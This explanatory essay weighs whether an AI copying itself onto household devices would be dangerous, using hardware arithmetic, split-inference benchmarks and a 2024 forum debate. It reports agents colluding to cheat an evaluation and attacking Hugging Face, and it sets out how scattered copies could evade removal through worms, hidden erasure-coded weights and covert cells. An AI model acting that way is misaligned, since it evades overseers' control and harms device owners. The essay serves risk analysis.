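# Would an AI spread across scattered consumer hardware still be dangerous?

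## What an AI model needs in order to run, and what the dispute is about

In AI safety research, autonomous replication means that an AI system copies itself onto new computers and runs there without human help. The strongest AI models run in data centres, buildings full of specialised chips that their owners can switch off. An AI scattered across home computers, gaming cards and household gadgets would have only ordinary networks to connect them. These machines are small and slow, and people unplug them, but there are a great many of them and hardly anyone monitors them. Whether such an AI would still be dangerous became a public dispute in October 2026, when Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, reported experiments suggesting that small models may be months away from copying themselves across devices such as smart ovens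 and off-brand Android TV boxes. Both are researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

Much of the argument turns on what has to be on a machine before a model can run there.

### Storing, running and training a model

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, consists of a long list of numbers and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. The numbers are called parameters, and the file that holds them is called the model's weights. The program differs little from one model to the next, and anyone can get a version of it. The weights are the part that is expensive to produce, and anyone who has them can run or copy the model. Developers of frontier models, the most capable models at any given time, mostly keep their weights secret. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model.

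Storing a model takes only disk space, so a cheap laptop can hold a model that it could never run.

Running a model, called inference, means loading its weights into fast working memory and using them to generate text from input text. The model handles text in tokens, chunks that are on average a little shorter than an English word. It produces one token at a time, and the processor has to go through the weights again for each one.

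Training sets the model's parameters. A training program repeatedly feeds the model huge amounts of text, measures how far its output is from the target and adjusts every parameter slightly. It also has to store several other numbers for each parameter to guide the adjustments. A common training method needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, while running a compressed copy of the model needs about half a byte. For a model with 30 billion parameters, that is 480 GB to train and 15 GB to run. Training a frontier model also occupies many thousands of data-centre chips for weeks or months. Some methods need fewer resources because they adjust only a small part of a finished model, but a machine that runs a model comfortably usually has far too little memory and computing power to train one like it.

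### How much memory a model takes

The memory that the weights fill is simple to work out:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers have commonly released weights at 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, so a 30-billion-parameter model takes up 60 GB. Quantisation shrinks the model by rounding each parameter so that it fits in fewer bits. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 different values, while 4 bits can represent only 16. Rounding to 4 bits usually reduces the model's quality a little, and going below that reduces it a good deal more. At 4 bits, the same model takes up about 15 GB and a trillion-parameter model about 500 GB. Actual files are somewhat larger because most formats also store scaling factors that make the rounding more accurate.

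Developers seldom publish the size of their frontier models, so most figures are guesses. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that some are thought to have more than 5 trillion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, 5 trillion parameters would take up 2.5 TB.

The low end of the hardware range is the sort of Android TV box that the Anthropic researchers bought, which according to Nolan costs about $55 and has 4 GB of memory. The top gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, has 32 GB, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put its price at under $2,500. A data-centre server usually holds eight chips that work as one machine. Such a server has 640 GB if it uses Nvidia's H100, the chip that researchers often use as a unit of computing power, and more than 2 TB if it uses the newer B300.

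| Machine | Memory | Largest model whose weights fit at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Android TV box | 4 GB | 8 billion parameters |
| RTX 5090 gaming card | 32 GB | 64 billion |
| Server with eight H100 chips | 640 GB | about 1.3 trillion |
| Server with eight B300 chips | over 2,000 GB | over 4 trillion |

The right-hand column gives an upper limit that no machine reaches in practice, because the operating system also needs memory, as do the intermediate results that the program keeps for text it has already processed. These results grow with the length of the text. A TV box therefore holds well under 8 billion parameters at 4 bits, while a 30-billion-parameter model fits on the gaming card and leaves half its memory free. When Epoch AI studied what one such card can run, it listed models with between about 4 and 33 billion parameters.

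The classes are less distinct than the table suggests. Apple has sold a desktop computer with 512 GB of memory, in theory enough for a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits, but it is too expensive for most homes. A model too big for one machine can also run on several through split inference, in which each machine holds some of the model's layers (the successive stages of its arithmetic) and passes its results to the next. Together, 16 gaming cards or 125 TV boxes would have enough memory to hold the 500 GB model. But this can be slow. A 26-billion-parameter model that the Anthropic researchers split over 15 TV boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026).

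Even on a single machine, a model that fits in memory may run slowly, because the processor has to read the weights from memory for every token. The RTX 5090's memory moves about 1.8 TB a second, so a model with 15 GB of weights can produce at most about 120 tokens a second when it serves one stream of text. Cheap devices have far slower memory. Many recent models ease this limit by using only some of their weights for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3 30B-A3B, which is on Epoch AI's list, has about 30 billion weights, but the machine reads only about 3 billion of them for each token. All 30 billion still have to be in memory, since any of them may be needed for the next token.

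The table shows how large a model a device can hold, but not how capable that model is. Developers keep getting more ability out of the same number of parameters, so a model of the same size may be able to do more in a year or two.

### Breaking out and escaping

News reports in 2026 used "escape" for two quite different events, both involving agents. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it act, for instance by running commands or sending requests over the internet.

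When an agent breaks out of a test environment, its commands reach computers that its developer meant to keep off limits. The model's weights can remain on the developer's own chips, which compute every step the agent takes. In that case, the developer can stop the agent by stopping those chips. In a full escape, a working copy of the weights runs on machines that nobody supervises, and it keeps running even if the developer shuts down its whole data centre.

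The largest known breakout shows how much can happen without a full escape. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. Days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried it out (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated. According to *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026), they found that around 1,200 agents in separate test environments had worked together on a message board to cheat on the task OpenAI was evaluating them on. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, whose systems held the answers. OpenAI had missed several chances to notice, going back to late May.

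Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, uses this attack as the running example to classify what "rogue AI" can mean. AIs have already broken into other people's systems and broken out of containment, but Sourbut writes that full escape and the infiltration of an organisation from inside "remain hypothetical but perhaps nearby". So under this classification the attack was not a full escape, even though it involved 700 agents attacking another company.

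To escape fully, an AI model must do more than get past a barrier. *RepliBench*, a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute by Black, Stickland, Sourbut and colleagues, divides self-replication into four kinds of task: obtaining resources, getting the weights out of where they are stored, copying the system onto new computers, and staying there. A model's size affects several of these tasks. Over a connection of 100 megabits a second, a 15 GB model takes 20 minutes to send, whereas a 2.5 TB model takes more than two days and then needs one or more data-centre servers at the other end.

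With an open-weight model, one of the four tasks disappears, because nobody has to smuggle out weights that are already public. Zhou and Freeman describe an AI worm that could take the place of a break-out. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without human input. An AI worm would carry its model's weights along, or download them again from a public site, and run the model on each machine it took over. As with an escaped frontier model, the outcome would be a model running where no one is in charge of it.

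### The two claims in dispute

One side holds that an AI confined to scattered hardware would be too weak to threaten humanity (the weakness claim). The models that fit on such machines are small, splitting a larger one makes it slow, and household devices are unreliable. Another reason given is that the systems that most worry people need data centres, which, as Nolan notes, makes it easier for developers to monitor them and shut them down.

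Those who make the persistence claim reply that weak copies still matter. Each copy preserves the weights, and if the copies resist removal for long enough, they may grow back when conditions allow. Zhou and Freeman make part of this argument. They expect a replicator on household devices to spread slowly, taking days to double. It would still be difficult to stop, because no single machine or company would control all the copies.

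The two claims are compatible. The weakness claim is about what the copies can do while they are stuck on poor machines, and the persistence claim is about what may happen later if nobody manages to delete them all. Some of the public dispute has therefore been between people answering different questions. The real disagreement is over four factual questions: how good a model scattered machines can run, how soon small models will gain the abilities that now require large ones, whether defenders can remove copies faster than new ones appear, and whether a few surviving copies could ever get back to large numbers or high capability.

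People also disagree about whether any of this is more than speculation. According to The Dispute Index, Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, replied to the Anthropic post that its experiments showed no self-replication at all. If Kurtzer is right, the persistence claim loses its most direct evidence. It could still be true, because it is about what copies could do once something had made them.

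### Three meanings of "dangerous"

A caption in Nolan's article warns of "a new and more dangerous era" of AI spreading like worms. "Dangerous" could mean at least three things there, and people in the debate often switch between them.

In the most demanding sense, "dangerous" means that the AI could overpower humanity by taking control from people, or killing them, despite organised resistance. Governments and companies would defend themselves with data centres and the frontier models running in them, so a scattered AI would have to be stronger than those defences, not just match what frontier models could do a few years earlier. The weakness claim is strongest against this kind of danger.

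An AI can also be dangerous by a much lower standard, which is that it could do serious harm. Ordinary computer crime already meets that standard. Sourbut puts the worldwide damage from cybercriminals, viruses and the like at trillions of dollars a year, with some attacks threatening lives, but judges the problem largely manageable. A small model that broke into hospitals or emptied bank accounts would be dangerous in this sense even if it had no prospect of taking over anything. A criminal can already download an open-weight model and use it this way. The main difference with a model that replicated itself is that there might be no operator to arrest and no company able to cut off the service.

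An AI's ability to survive removal depends on how many copies exist and how well hidden they are, and hardly at all on how capable they are. The Conficker worm, which contained no AI, appeared in 2008 and still infected neglected Windows machines more than a decade later, though nobody considered it a threat to humanity's survival. Conversely, a frontier model in a single data centre might be formidable and still stop running within minutes of someone cutting the power.

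An AI that cannot overpower anyone is not necessarily harmless, and people may not be able to get rid of it if they change their minds. But even if they could not delete every copy, it would not follow that the AI threatens humanity. That conclusion depends on regrowth, the return of a small surviving population to large numbers or high capability, and anyone who relies on regrowth needs specific evidence for it.

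## The case that scattered hardware makes an AI too weak to be dangerous

The weakness claim is about overpowering humanity, not about lesser harms. At its strongest, the argument runs like this:

1. Overpowering humanity would take very capable models, working fast and in large numbers.
2. Models that capable need dense clusters, which are large groups of data-centre chips with very fast links between them.
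3. Scattered machines cannot replace a dense cluster, however many of them there are.
4. So an AI confined to scattered machines could not overpower humanity.

People often add that defenders would have far stronger AI running in data centres. This advantage would still matter even if scattered machines could run fairly good models.

Speed and numbers probably matter, because people would resist. Governments and companies would look for the AI, cut off its machines and repair what it had broken, and it would have to keep ahead of them in many places at once. An AI that needed a day for what its opponents do in half an hour would lose most of those contests. A patient plan, such as slowly gaining influence over officials, might not need much speed. But keeping the defenders from seeing through such a plan would still take a very capable model.

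### Who holds this view

Security experts tend to base this argument on the size of the files. In May 2026, Palisade Research published an experiment in which AI agents broke into a series of deliberately vulnerable computers and set up working copies of a model on them. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, said that self-replication by something as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos model was "not currently feasible, due to the intense resource requirements involved". Antoine Casanova-Mazet, head of innovation at HIM Business School, noted that the agent had to copy about 119 GB of weights to each new machine, and called it "more a worm with a planner attached, not consciousness scaling".

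Sending 119 GB at 100 megabits a second takes more than two and a half hours, and experts told Live Science that moving such files around a monitored company network would probably look suspicious. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, agrees that the covert spread of a current large model would be easy to detect, but adds that better hardware and algorithms may change this. Watkins also allows for change by saying "currently". Casanova-Mazet thought the new development was the trend, with the success rate of Anthropic's models at the whole task rising from 6% to 81% within 12 months.

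On AI safety forums, some writers say a dangerous AI would need at least a linked cluster of data-centre chips, with guesses ranging from about a hundred chips to many thousands. Even the low end is more than it takes to run a very large model, which a single eight-chip server can do. But these writers are mostly guessing, because nobody knows what a future, much more capable system would need. Other people can check their claim that home internet connections are far too slow to join many small machines into one large one.

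### Why the strongest models run in clusters

The chips in a data-centre server work together on each layer of a model, a method called tensor parallelism. Each chip holds a slice of the layer's weights, and the chips read their slices at the same time, so their memory speeds add up. One H100 can read about 3.35 TB a second from its memory, so eight can read about 27 TB a second. If a model has 500 GB of weights and uses all of them for every token, such a server could produce at most about 54 tokens a second for one stream of text.

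But the chips have to combine their partial results inside every layer before starting the next. Within a server, this takes a tiny fraction of a second. If the chips were in different homes and each exchange took 50 milliseconds, a model with 80 layers would need at least four seconds per token just for the exchanges. Chen, Duan and colleagues therefore rule out using the method over the internet in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (2026). They put typical home connections at 20 to 500 megabits a second, which makes communication 500 to 2,000 times slower than over the links inside a cluster.

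### How split inference works

Split inference avoids most of these exchanges because each machine holds whole layers and needs to communicate only after running them all.

The best-known system of this kind is Petals, which lets volunteers pool their graphics cards to run models that none of them could run alone. *Petals* (2022) introduced it, and Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues (2023), in *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet*, describe how a later version works. The user's computer, called the client, starts the process:

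1. The client looks up which machines hold which layers, and picks a chain of machines that together hold all of them. It chooses the chain that it expects to be fastest, based on the speed of each machine and the network delay.
2. It converts the input text into lists of numbers and sends them to the first machine.
3. The first machine runs them through its layers and sends the result to the second, which does the same, and so on down the chain.
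4. The client gets the last machine's output and uses it to pick the next token.
5. The client sends the new token down the chain. Each machine has kept its intermediate results for the earlier tokens, so only the new token has to make the trip.

Very little data travels at each step, about 24 kilobytes per token for a model the size of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. The problem is the number of trips, because the model produces one token at a time. A text of 1,000 tokens on a chain of 16 machines takes 16,000 trips over the network, one after another.

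Petals was a real achievement. Its main test model was BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters and was one of the largest open-weight models of its time. According to Borzunov and colleagues, even an RTX 3070, a mid-range gaming card, can do the arithmetic for one BLOOM token in under a second, but holding the uncompressed model would take 44 such cards. The usual alternative was to keep the weights in a computer's ordinary memory and load them onto one card a few layers at a time, reloading them for every token. This would have produced at most 0.18 tokens a second. Petals reached 0.83 on 14 real machines across Europe and North America, some of them personal computers and others in university labs.

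### Two limits on speed

The first limit is the time that a processor takes to read the weights from memory for each token. For one stream of text:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

Adding machines to a chain doesn't raise this limit. Each token passes through the machines in sequence, so only one machine at a time reads its share of the weights for that token. If the machines are identical, the total reading time is the same as if one of them held the whole model.

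The second limit comes from the network. Each token has to wait for every hop, meaning every trip from one machine to the next. Song, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Speculative Decoding in Decentralized LLM Inference*, write the time per token on N machines as

time per token = computing time + (N − 1) × delay per hop

This leaves out the trip back to the start, which must happen before the next token can begin. That trip brings the total to N hops.

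The trillion-parameter model with 500 GB of weights only just fits on sixteen 32 GB gaming cards. If each hop takes 50 milliseconds, the sixteen hops take 0.8 seconds per token, so the chain can produce at most 1.25 tokens a second, even if the cards do their own work instantly. If the model uses all of its weights for every token, reading them on RTX 5090 cards adds almost 0.3 seconds and lowers the speed to about 0.9 tokens a second. The eight-chip server could be nearly 60 times faster.

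One token a second is roughly the speed of a decent typist, but models that work as agents write a great deal, including long stretches of reasoning. A 100,000-token task would take this chain at least 22 hours and the server about half an hour.

The result depends heavily on the delay per hop. Fifty milliseconds is reasonable for machines spread over a continent, but the delay can be much shorter within a region. At 10 milliseconds per hop, the same chain would produce about 2.3 tokens a second. *Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that limits this delay by keeping each chain within one region and using as few machines as possible. It reports that each extra machine in a chain adds more communication time than it saves in computing time. An AI that had to use whatever machines it could break into would have less choice.

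### What researchers have measured

Measured speeds match the arithmetic. When Borzunov and colleagues ran BLOOM on three data-centre chips, cutting the network's capacity from 1,000 to 100 megabits a second slowed the model only from 1.71 to 1.66 tokens a second. Also raising the round-trip delay from under 5 milliseconds to 100 slowed it to 1.23.

Chen and colleagues ran a 30-billion-parameter model on three RTX 5090 cards, first in one data centre and then in three American states. Communication took 18% of the time in the data centre and 57% across the three states, even though there were only three machines and they were fairly close together. They then built BloomBee, a system based on Petals that compresses the data sent between machines and is designed to keep every machine busy.

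A chain of just two machines is faster, as Cunningham (2026) shows in *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*. To keep the user's text private, Cunningham put the first and last layers of a model on a gaming card and the rest on a rented data-centre chip.

| Test | Model size | Machines | Network | Tokens per second, one stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borzunov and colleagues | 176 billion | 14, on two continents | Real internet | 0.83 |
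| Chen and colleagues | 30 billion | 3 | 20 megabits a second, simulated | About 2 |
| Cunningham | 12 billion | 2 | About 80 ms round trip | 7.8–8.7 |
| Cunningham | 7 billion | 2 | About 80 ms round trip | 8.7–9.3 |

The rows can't be compared directly because the hardware differs. All of these tests used models far smaller than today's largest, which would need longer chains. They also all ran on graphics cards or data-centre chips, which are much faster than the chips in most household devices. The television boxes that Anthropic's researchers linked together were slower than any system in the table.

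Reading is faster than writing. A chain of machines can process many tokens of existing text together, so the delay from the hops between machines occurs only once for the whole batch. The 14 machines that wrote 0.83 tokens a second could read a short text at about 33 tokens a second. An AI on such a chain could therefore read documents at a tolerable speed and would be slow mainly when it had to think or write.

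### Running many streams at once

The usual reply to these figures is that a chain can work on several texts at once. While the second machine handles one text, the first can start on another. Each machine can also process several texts together, reading its weights once for all of them, and this batching raises total output a lot. In one of the Petals tests, ten gaming cards ran BLOOM at 1.65 tokens a second for a single user. With ten users at once on the same fast network, each still got 1.17, for a total of nearly 12.

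Batching doesn't speed up any single line of thought. Chen and colleagues report that BloomBee reached 67 tokens a second on slow links, but it was writing 32 texts at once, so each got about two tokens a second. They say they are aiming for total output and have in mind jobs that can wait, such as processing large sets of documents.

How much this helps a scattered AI depends on the job. Thirty-two slow streams can write 32 fraudulent emails at once, or try 32 ways into a network, but they can't finish a long problem any sooner if each step depends on the last. Adding more compromised computers has the same effect, because it adds streams without making any of them faster. So scattered hardware might supply the large numbers that a takeover would need according to the weakness argument, but not the speed.

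Batching also takes memory, because each text needs its own store of intermediate results. Borzunov and colleagues calculate that for a model of GPT-3's size, a single text of 2,048 tokens takes up 9.6 GB. Newer designs need much less, but each card in the example above has less than 1 GB free after loading its share of the weights. To handle many texts at once, the chain would need more cards, and therefore more hops.

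### Guessing several tokens ahead

The ceiling of 1.25 tokens a second holds only if each trip down the chain produces one token. Speculative decoding can produce more than one. A small, fast model predicts the next several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, keeping those before the first one it rejects. Song and colleagues made two 8-billion-parameter models up to 2.6 times faster this way, with an average of nearly four tokens accepted per round. If the sixteen-card chain did equally well, it would produce three to five tokens a second.

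That is probably optimistic. Song and colleagues ran their tests on data-centre chips with extremely fast links. Cunningham used a simpler method, which needs no second model, over a real long-distance connection and got only 1.2 to 1.3 tokens per trip. Guessing also makes each message larger, because the machines have to pass along results for every guessed token. BloomBee can guess ahead too, but in tests by Chen and colleagues it did so only on a data-centre network and turned the feature off on every slower connection. Most of those tests handled 32 texts at once, and several guesses for each text made the messages too big. So an AI on home connections would have trouble getting the full benefit of both batching and guessing.

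### Models that read only part of their weights

Recent models that read only some of their weights for each token use a design called mixture of experts. Their layers contain many alternative blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them each time.

This speeds up a chain of home computers only modestly. Suppose the trillion-parameter model uses only 40 billion parameters per token. The cards would then read 20 GB per token instead of 500, which takes about a hundredth of a second. But each token still has to pass through every layer in order, so the chain still has sixteen hops, and the speed rises only from about 0.9 to 1.2 tokens a second. Putting different experts on different machines would be slower, because every layer would need its own round trip. *GenomeOcean Anywhere* (2026), which describes a system for running genetics models in web browsers,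 reports that with a 40-millisecond round trip, a two-machine chain took 0.154 seconds per token, compared with 1.07 seconds when the experts were on separate machines.

Batching also works less well with these models. Different texts use different experts, so each reading of an expert's weights serves fewer texts. *The qs Inequality* (2026) gives the average number of texts served per reading as the number of texts, times the experts used per token, divided by the total number of experts. With 32 texts and 8 of 128 experts used per token, each reading serves two texts on average. In a model that uses all its weights, one reading would serve all 32.

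Mixture-of-experts models matter more on a single computer with plenty of ordinary memory or disk space, because it doesn't have to wait for a network. Suram (2026), in *Cacheable by Design?*, tested this on a home PC with an 8 GB gaming card and 32 GB of ordinary memory. The model, a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, takes up 134 GB but reads only about 12 GB per token. Since about 70% of it had to stay on a disk that delivers 2.4 GB a second, it produced 0.44 tokens a second at best. Processing eight texts at once raised total output by about half, but at 32 the computer spent so much time swapping data in and out of memory that total output fell below the rate for a single text.

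Suram estimates that keeping recently used experts in fast memory would bring the speed to about 0.9 tokens a second, and that reaching ten would take about 70 GB of fast memory, which people can buy in a computer. If the whole model had been in this PC's ordinary memory, which delivers about 50 GB a second, the same calculation would allow about four tokens a second. On more expensive hardware, *FreeToken* (2026) reports running a 433 GB model that uses 40 billion parameters per token on a single workstation card, with help from the computer's main memory.

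One expensive workstation can now run a very large model, which weakens the premise that capable models need dense clusters. Such workstations are rare, though, and few of them are in homes. An AI that depended on them would have few machines to run on, and if it used all of a machine's memory and slowed it down, the owner would probably notice.

### Machines that switch off

A chain works only if every machine in it works. *Replica-Aware Split Inference for Edge IoT Systems* (2026), which deals with very small internet-connected devices, starts from the fact that one failed device stops the whole model. If each machine is online 95% of the time, the chance that all sixteen are online at once is

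0.95¹⁶ ≈ 0.44

so the chain is whole only 44% of the time. The obvious remedy is to keep spare copies. If two machines hold each set of layers, both are offline only 0.25% of the time, and the chance that every set is available is

0.9975¹⁶ ≈ 0.96

Doubling the number of machines thus turns a chain that is broken more than half the time into one that works 96% of the time. Longer chains need more spares. If the same 500 GB model were split across 125 television boxes, all 125 would have to be on for it to work. If each box were on 95% of the time, that would happen about 0.2% of the time. With two boxes for each set of layers, the model would work 73% of the time, and with three, 98%.

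These figures assume that machines go offline independently. But people in the same time zone tend to switch off their computers at about the same time of night, so the spares would need to be in other time zones, which makes the hops between machines longer.

When a machine drops out while the model is generating a text, its intermediate results are also lost. In Petals, the client keeps a record of what it sent to each machine, so a replacement can rebuild those results. To test this method, Borzunov and colleagues split a 7-billion-parameter model across four graphics cards and made some of the transfers between them fail at random. When one transfer in a thousand failed, Petals generated a 1,024-token text at 7.8 tokens a second, compared with about 0.5 for a system that started over after each failure. When one in a hundred failed, Petals still generated 2.2 tokens a second, while the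 system that started over did not finish within an hour.

When a machine switches off, its replacement must already have the right weights, because sending one card's share of the 500 GB model, about 31 GB, takes some 40 minutes at 100 megabits a second. But disk space for spare copies is cheap. Unreliable machines are therefore a weaker objection to scattered AI than slow networks, since extra machines can replace the ones that switch off but can't reduce the time data takes to travel between machines.

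### Models that fit on one card

The arithmetic about chains doesn't apply to a model that fits on a single machine. A 15 GB model on one RTX 5090 can produce up to about 120 tokens a second, which is faster than the 500 GB model on the eight-chip server. If half the machines are off, half the copies stop and the rest run as before. A scattered AI made of small models could therefore run many fast copies at once.

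I think this is the most serious reply to the weakness argument. The argument then depends on how capable small models are now and how quickly they are improving.

Hintze has some evidence on the first part. Hintze tested whether models could write a program that, when run, trains a tiny new language model that can write out the same program and so repeat the cycle. Five of nine flagship models succeeded, as did two of seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. None of the 18 models that Hintze ran locally at 4 bits succeeded, and the largest of those had 30 billion parameters. Hintze thinks this suggests that models small enough to run locally can't yet write what they would need to replicate themselves.

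The two open-weight models that succeeded, Qwen3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B, cast doubt on that conclusion. With its weights rounded to 4 bits, either would take up about half the memory of a 32 GB gaming card, though the rounding might remove its ability to do the task. The task was also narrow. A model that can write a short training program may still be unable to break into a computer, and is a very long way from being able to overpower anyone. At the end of 2026, the models that fit on one gaming card are clearly weaker than the best ones, but it is unclear how long any particular gap will last.

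### Defenders with stronger AI

The argument from defenders' AI is meant to hold even if small models become very good. A data centre can run a much larger model than a gaming card can, and can run many copies of it at full speed. Most methods that improve small models can improve large ones too. So if a home computer in a few years can run a model as good as today's best, it will face defenders' models several years ahead of it. An ability that would be alarming today might be routine by then, because defenders will already have used better models to find and fix the weaknesses it could exploit.

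An escaped AI would face the same problem in making money. If it tried trading, writing software or committing fraud, it would be competing with companies and criminals who can use stronger models. It would also have to outbid them to rent better hardware.

This is a better argument against a takeover than the one about slow networks, because it doesn't depend on any particular speed or model size. But it rests on three assumptions about the defenders.

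Defenders have to be able to trust their own AI. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were running on behalf of OpenAI, so strong models in data centres will not necessarily help defenders. If the strongest models were untrustworthy, people might have to restrict them or shut them down just when they needed them most.

Defenders also have to keep their lead. If governments agreed to stop running the largest models, for instance because they had found them to be unsafe, the gap between defenders' models and the AI loose on home computers would shrink. It would not disappear, because defenders could still run older models in data centres, with far more computing power than any scattered AI could gather.

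Finally, the defenders' AI has to reach the machines that need defending. A frontier model may find a flaw in a cheap television box within minutes and write a fix for it, but someone still has to install the fix on millions of boxes, many of them from manufacturers that no longer send out updates, or never did. The owners may not know that anything is wrong. The side with the data centres would have an enormous advantage in a contest over power grids, banks and armies, but a much smaller one in cleaning up every neglected device in people's homes.

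## The case that weak copies matter if they persist

The persistence claim begins with those neglected devices. People who make it can accept nearly everything in the weakness argument, because theirs is about what happens later:

1. Weights are information, so one intact copy is enough to restore the model exactly.
2. To get rid of the model, people have to remove every copy. If they miss one, the model survives.
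3. Weights don't wear out, so a surviving copy can wait for years.
4. Conditions may improve for it in the meantime. Home computers may become able to run better models, or defenders may lose interest.
5. So a model that is harmless when it gets loose may do great harm later, and by then nobody can call it back.

The second step is stronger than it may look. Suppose that 10,000 machines hold a copy and that a clean-up campaign has a 99.9% chance of removing each one. On average, ten copies would remain, and the chance of removing all 10,000 would be about 1 in 22,000. To have an even chance of removing every copy, the campaign would need a 99.993% chance of removing each one.

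This assumes that each copy survives or fails independently of the others, which is unlikely. If all the copies rely on the same program, one software update might stop nearly all of them. A whole group might also survive together, such as copies on unplugged drives in drawers.

The third step is true of the numbers that make up the model, but the disks holding them don't last forever. If owners wipe, lose or throw away a tenth of the disks each year and nothing makes new copies, 10,000 copies shrink to about 1,200 after 20 years and about 50 after 50 years. The last copy would probably disappear after about 90 years. That is a long time, but a model stored on a disk doesn't change. Its training covers only the software flaws people knew about at the time, and each year fewer machines still have them.

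### Running copies and stored weights

The argument covers two situations that people often confuse. In one, small models keep running on scattered machines and copying themselves to new ones, like the AI worm that Zhou and Freeman describe. In the other, the scattered machines only store a model far too large for them to run.

Copies are easy to store, since even a 2.5 TB model fits on an ordinary external drive. Running copies use memory, electricity and network traffic, any of which can reveal them. A stored file is much harder to notice, and encryption can hide what it contains.

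The file could also be split across machines. Storage companies protect data with erasure codes, which add redundant pieces so that any large enough set of pieces can rebuild the original. A program could turn the 2.5 TB file into 100 pieces of 50 GB each, any 50 of which would be enough. If 40% of the machines then disappeared at random, the chance of recovering the file would still be about 98%. Cutting the file into 50 pieces and keeping two copies of each would take the same space, but the chance would be only about 0.02%, because losing both copies of any one piece ruins the whole file.

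But a stored model can't do anything. Someone or something has to know that it exists, find the pieces, have the key if they are encrypted, and start the model on data-centre hardware. Moving the data is the easiest step, and would take less than six hours if 50 home connections each uploaded a piece at 20 megabits a second.

A small program could keep a list of where the pieces are and occasionally try to get into a suitable server. It might be one of the small running models or something much simpler. However, the plan then depends on this program surviving too, and a program that runs and communicates is easier to detect than a file.

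A person could also restart the model, perhaps a criminal who wants to use it or someone curious. This seems the easier route because people can rent servers openly, but the danger then depends on a human decision. The weights must also have already left the developer's data centre through a theft, a leak or a full escape.

Popular open-weight models already persist in this sense, because so many people have downloaded them that no government could find and delete every copy. These models do harm when somebody uses them to do it, and unused copies have so far had no effect.

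### The 2024 forum exchange

AI safety researchers debated much of this in May and June 2024 on the linked forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. The debate began when Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, of the French AI safety centre CeSIA, warned in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (2024) that the field was neglecting AI systems that can copy themselves and adapt to whatever people do to stop them.

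Segerie mostly had in mind an agent that rents its computers. It opens a cloud account, pays for a machine, installs its weights and starts a new copy. If a graphics chip costs $1 an hour and the agent can reliably earn more than that, the number of copies can grow exponentially, though Segerie expected it to level off. By then people would already be sharing the model's weights on file-sharing networks. Segerie wrote that the model "only needs to persist in one place to spread again", so restarting every cloud provider's machines would not be enough. Individuals could relaunch the model, or it could "hibernate on local computers".

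Segerie thought early versions might be "very dumb" and that people could probably stop them if they caused enough disruption. Segerie saw the serious risk in systems that could adapt fully, for instance by retraining themselves slightly so that their files no longer matched a known fingerprint, and gave a 60% probability that such systems would lead to an irreversible process and a gradual loss of control.

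One commenter argued that companies would run profitable agents of their own, and that this competition would push the price of AI services down, or the cost of computing up, until an independent agent could no longer earn enough to keep running. This objection is weaker for copies on household hardware, because they pay no rent and the owner pays for the electricity.

The main opposing reply came from Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI. Ngo thought that such systems would exist at the fringes of society and constantly have to fight off attempts to shut them down. To stay relevant, they would also have to improve themselves as fast as the leading labs improved their models, with far less computing power. If they grew large enough to spend large sums of money, they would have to fool the police too. Ngo agreed that a superintelligent AI could do all this. But for AI at around human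 level, Ngo was more worried about the millions of models that people would deploy on purpose, some for very sensitive work.

Ngo also called replication a low bar, because most people could do the kinds of task involved in buying computing power, whereas the more plausible routes to catastrophe involve expert or superhuman hacking. When another participant objected that replication would take a decent software engineer, Ngo said that was probably right but stood by the overall point. Ngo added that researchers had started testing for replication because it was easier to measure than other dangerous abilities and roughly correlated with them, and that people had then come to treat it as a threat in its own right.

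A different commenter gave the most careful defence of persistence, arguing that roughly human-level rogue AIs might be difficult to shut down fully, even if the world tried hard. Agents with money could recruit people to buy graphics cards in shops, take deliveries through intermediaries or set up fake start-ups. They could split into dozens or hundreds of cells, each with its own security measures, so that finding one would not expose the rest. Insurgent groups and hacker networks have been hard to eliminate even when governments spent heavily on trying. The commenter said they were not claiming that the AIs could get 5% of the world's graphics chips, that the skills needed to evade shutdown would let them take over or do significant damage, or that fairly dumb replicating agents were a threat to focus on.

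Little of the thread was about household hardware. The cells would run on gaming cards and data-centre chips that the AI had bought or rented. When the participants calculated whether a very large model could run across several sites, they assumed 20 servers of eight H100 chips each, linked at a gigabyte a second, 16 times faster than even a 500-megabit home connection. So the thread supports the claim that a moderately well-funded AI would be hard to eradicate. Copies on TV boxes would have less money and ability, though their machines would be cheaper to replace and perhaps less closely watched.

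Weak copies might not need much skill to persist if nobody tried to remove them. Another participant knew of no law anywhere against an autonomous AI that otherwise obeys the law, and thought that removing one completely would require dozens of countries to cooperate. This participant saw only about a 60% chance that humanity would respond very cautiously, including by hunting down all such AIs.

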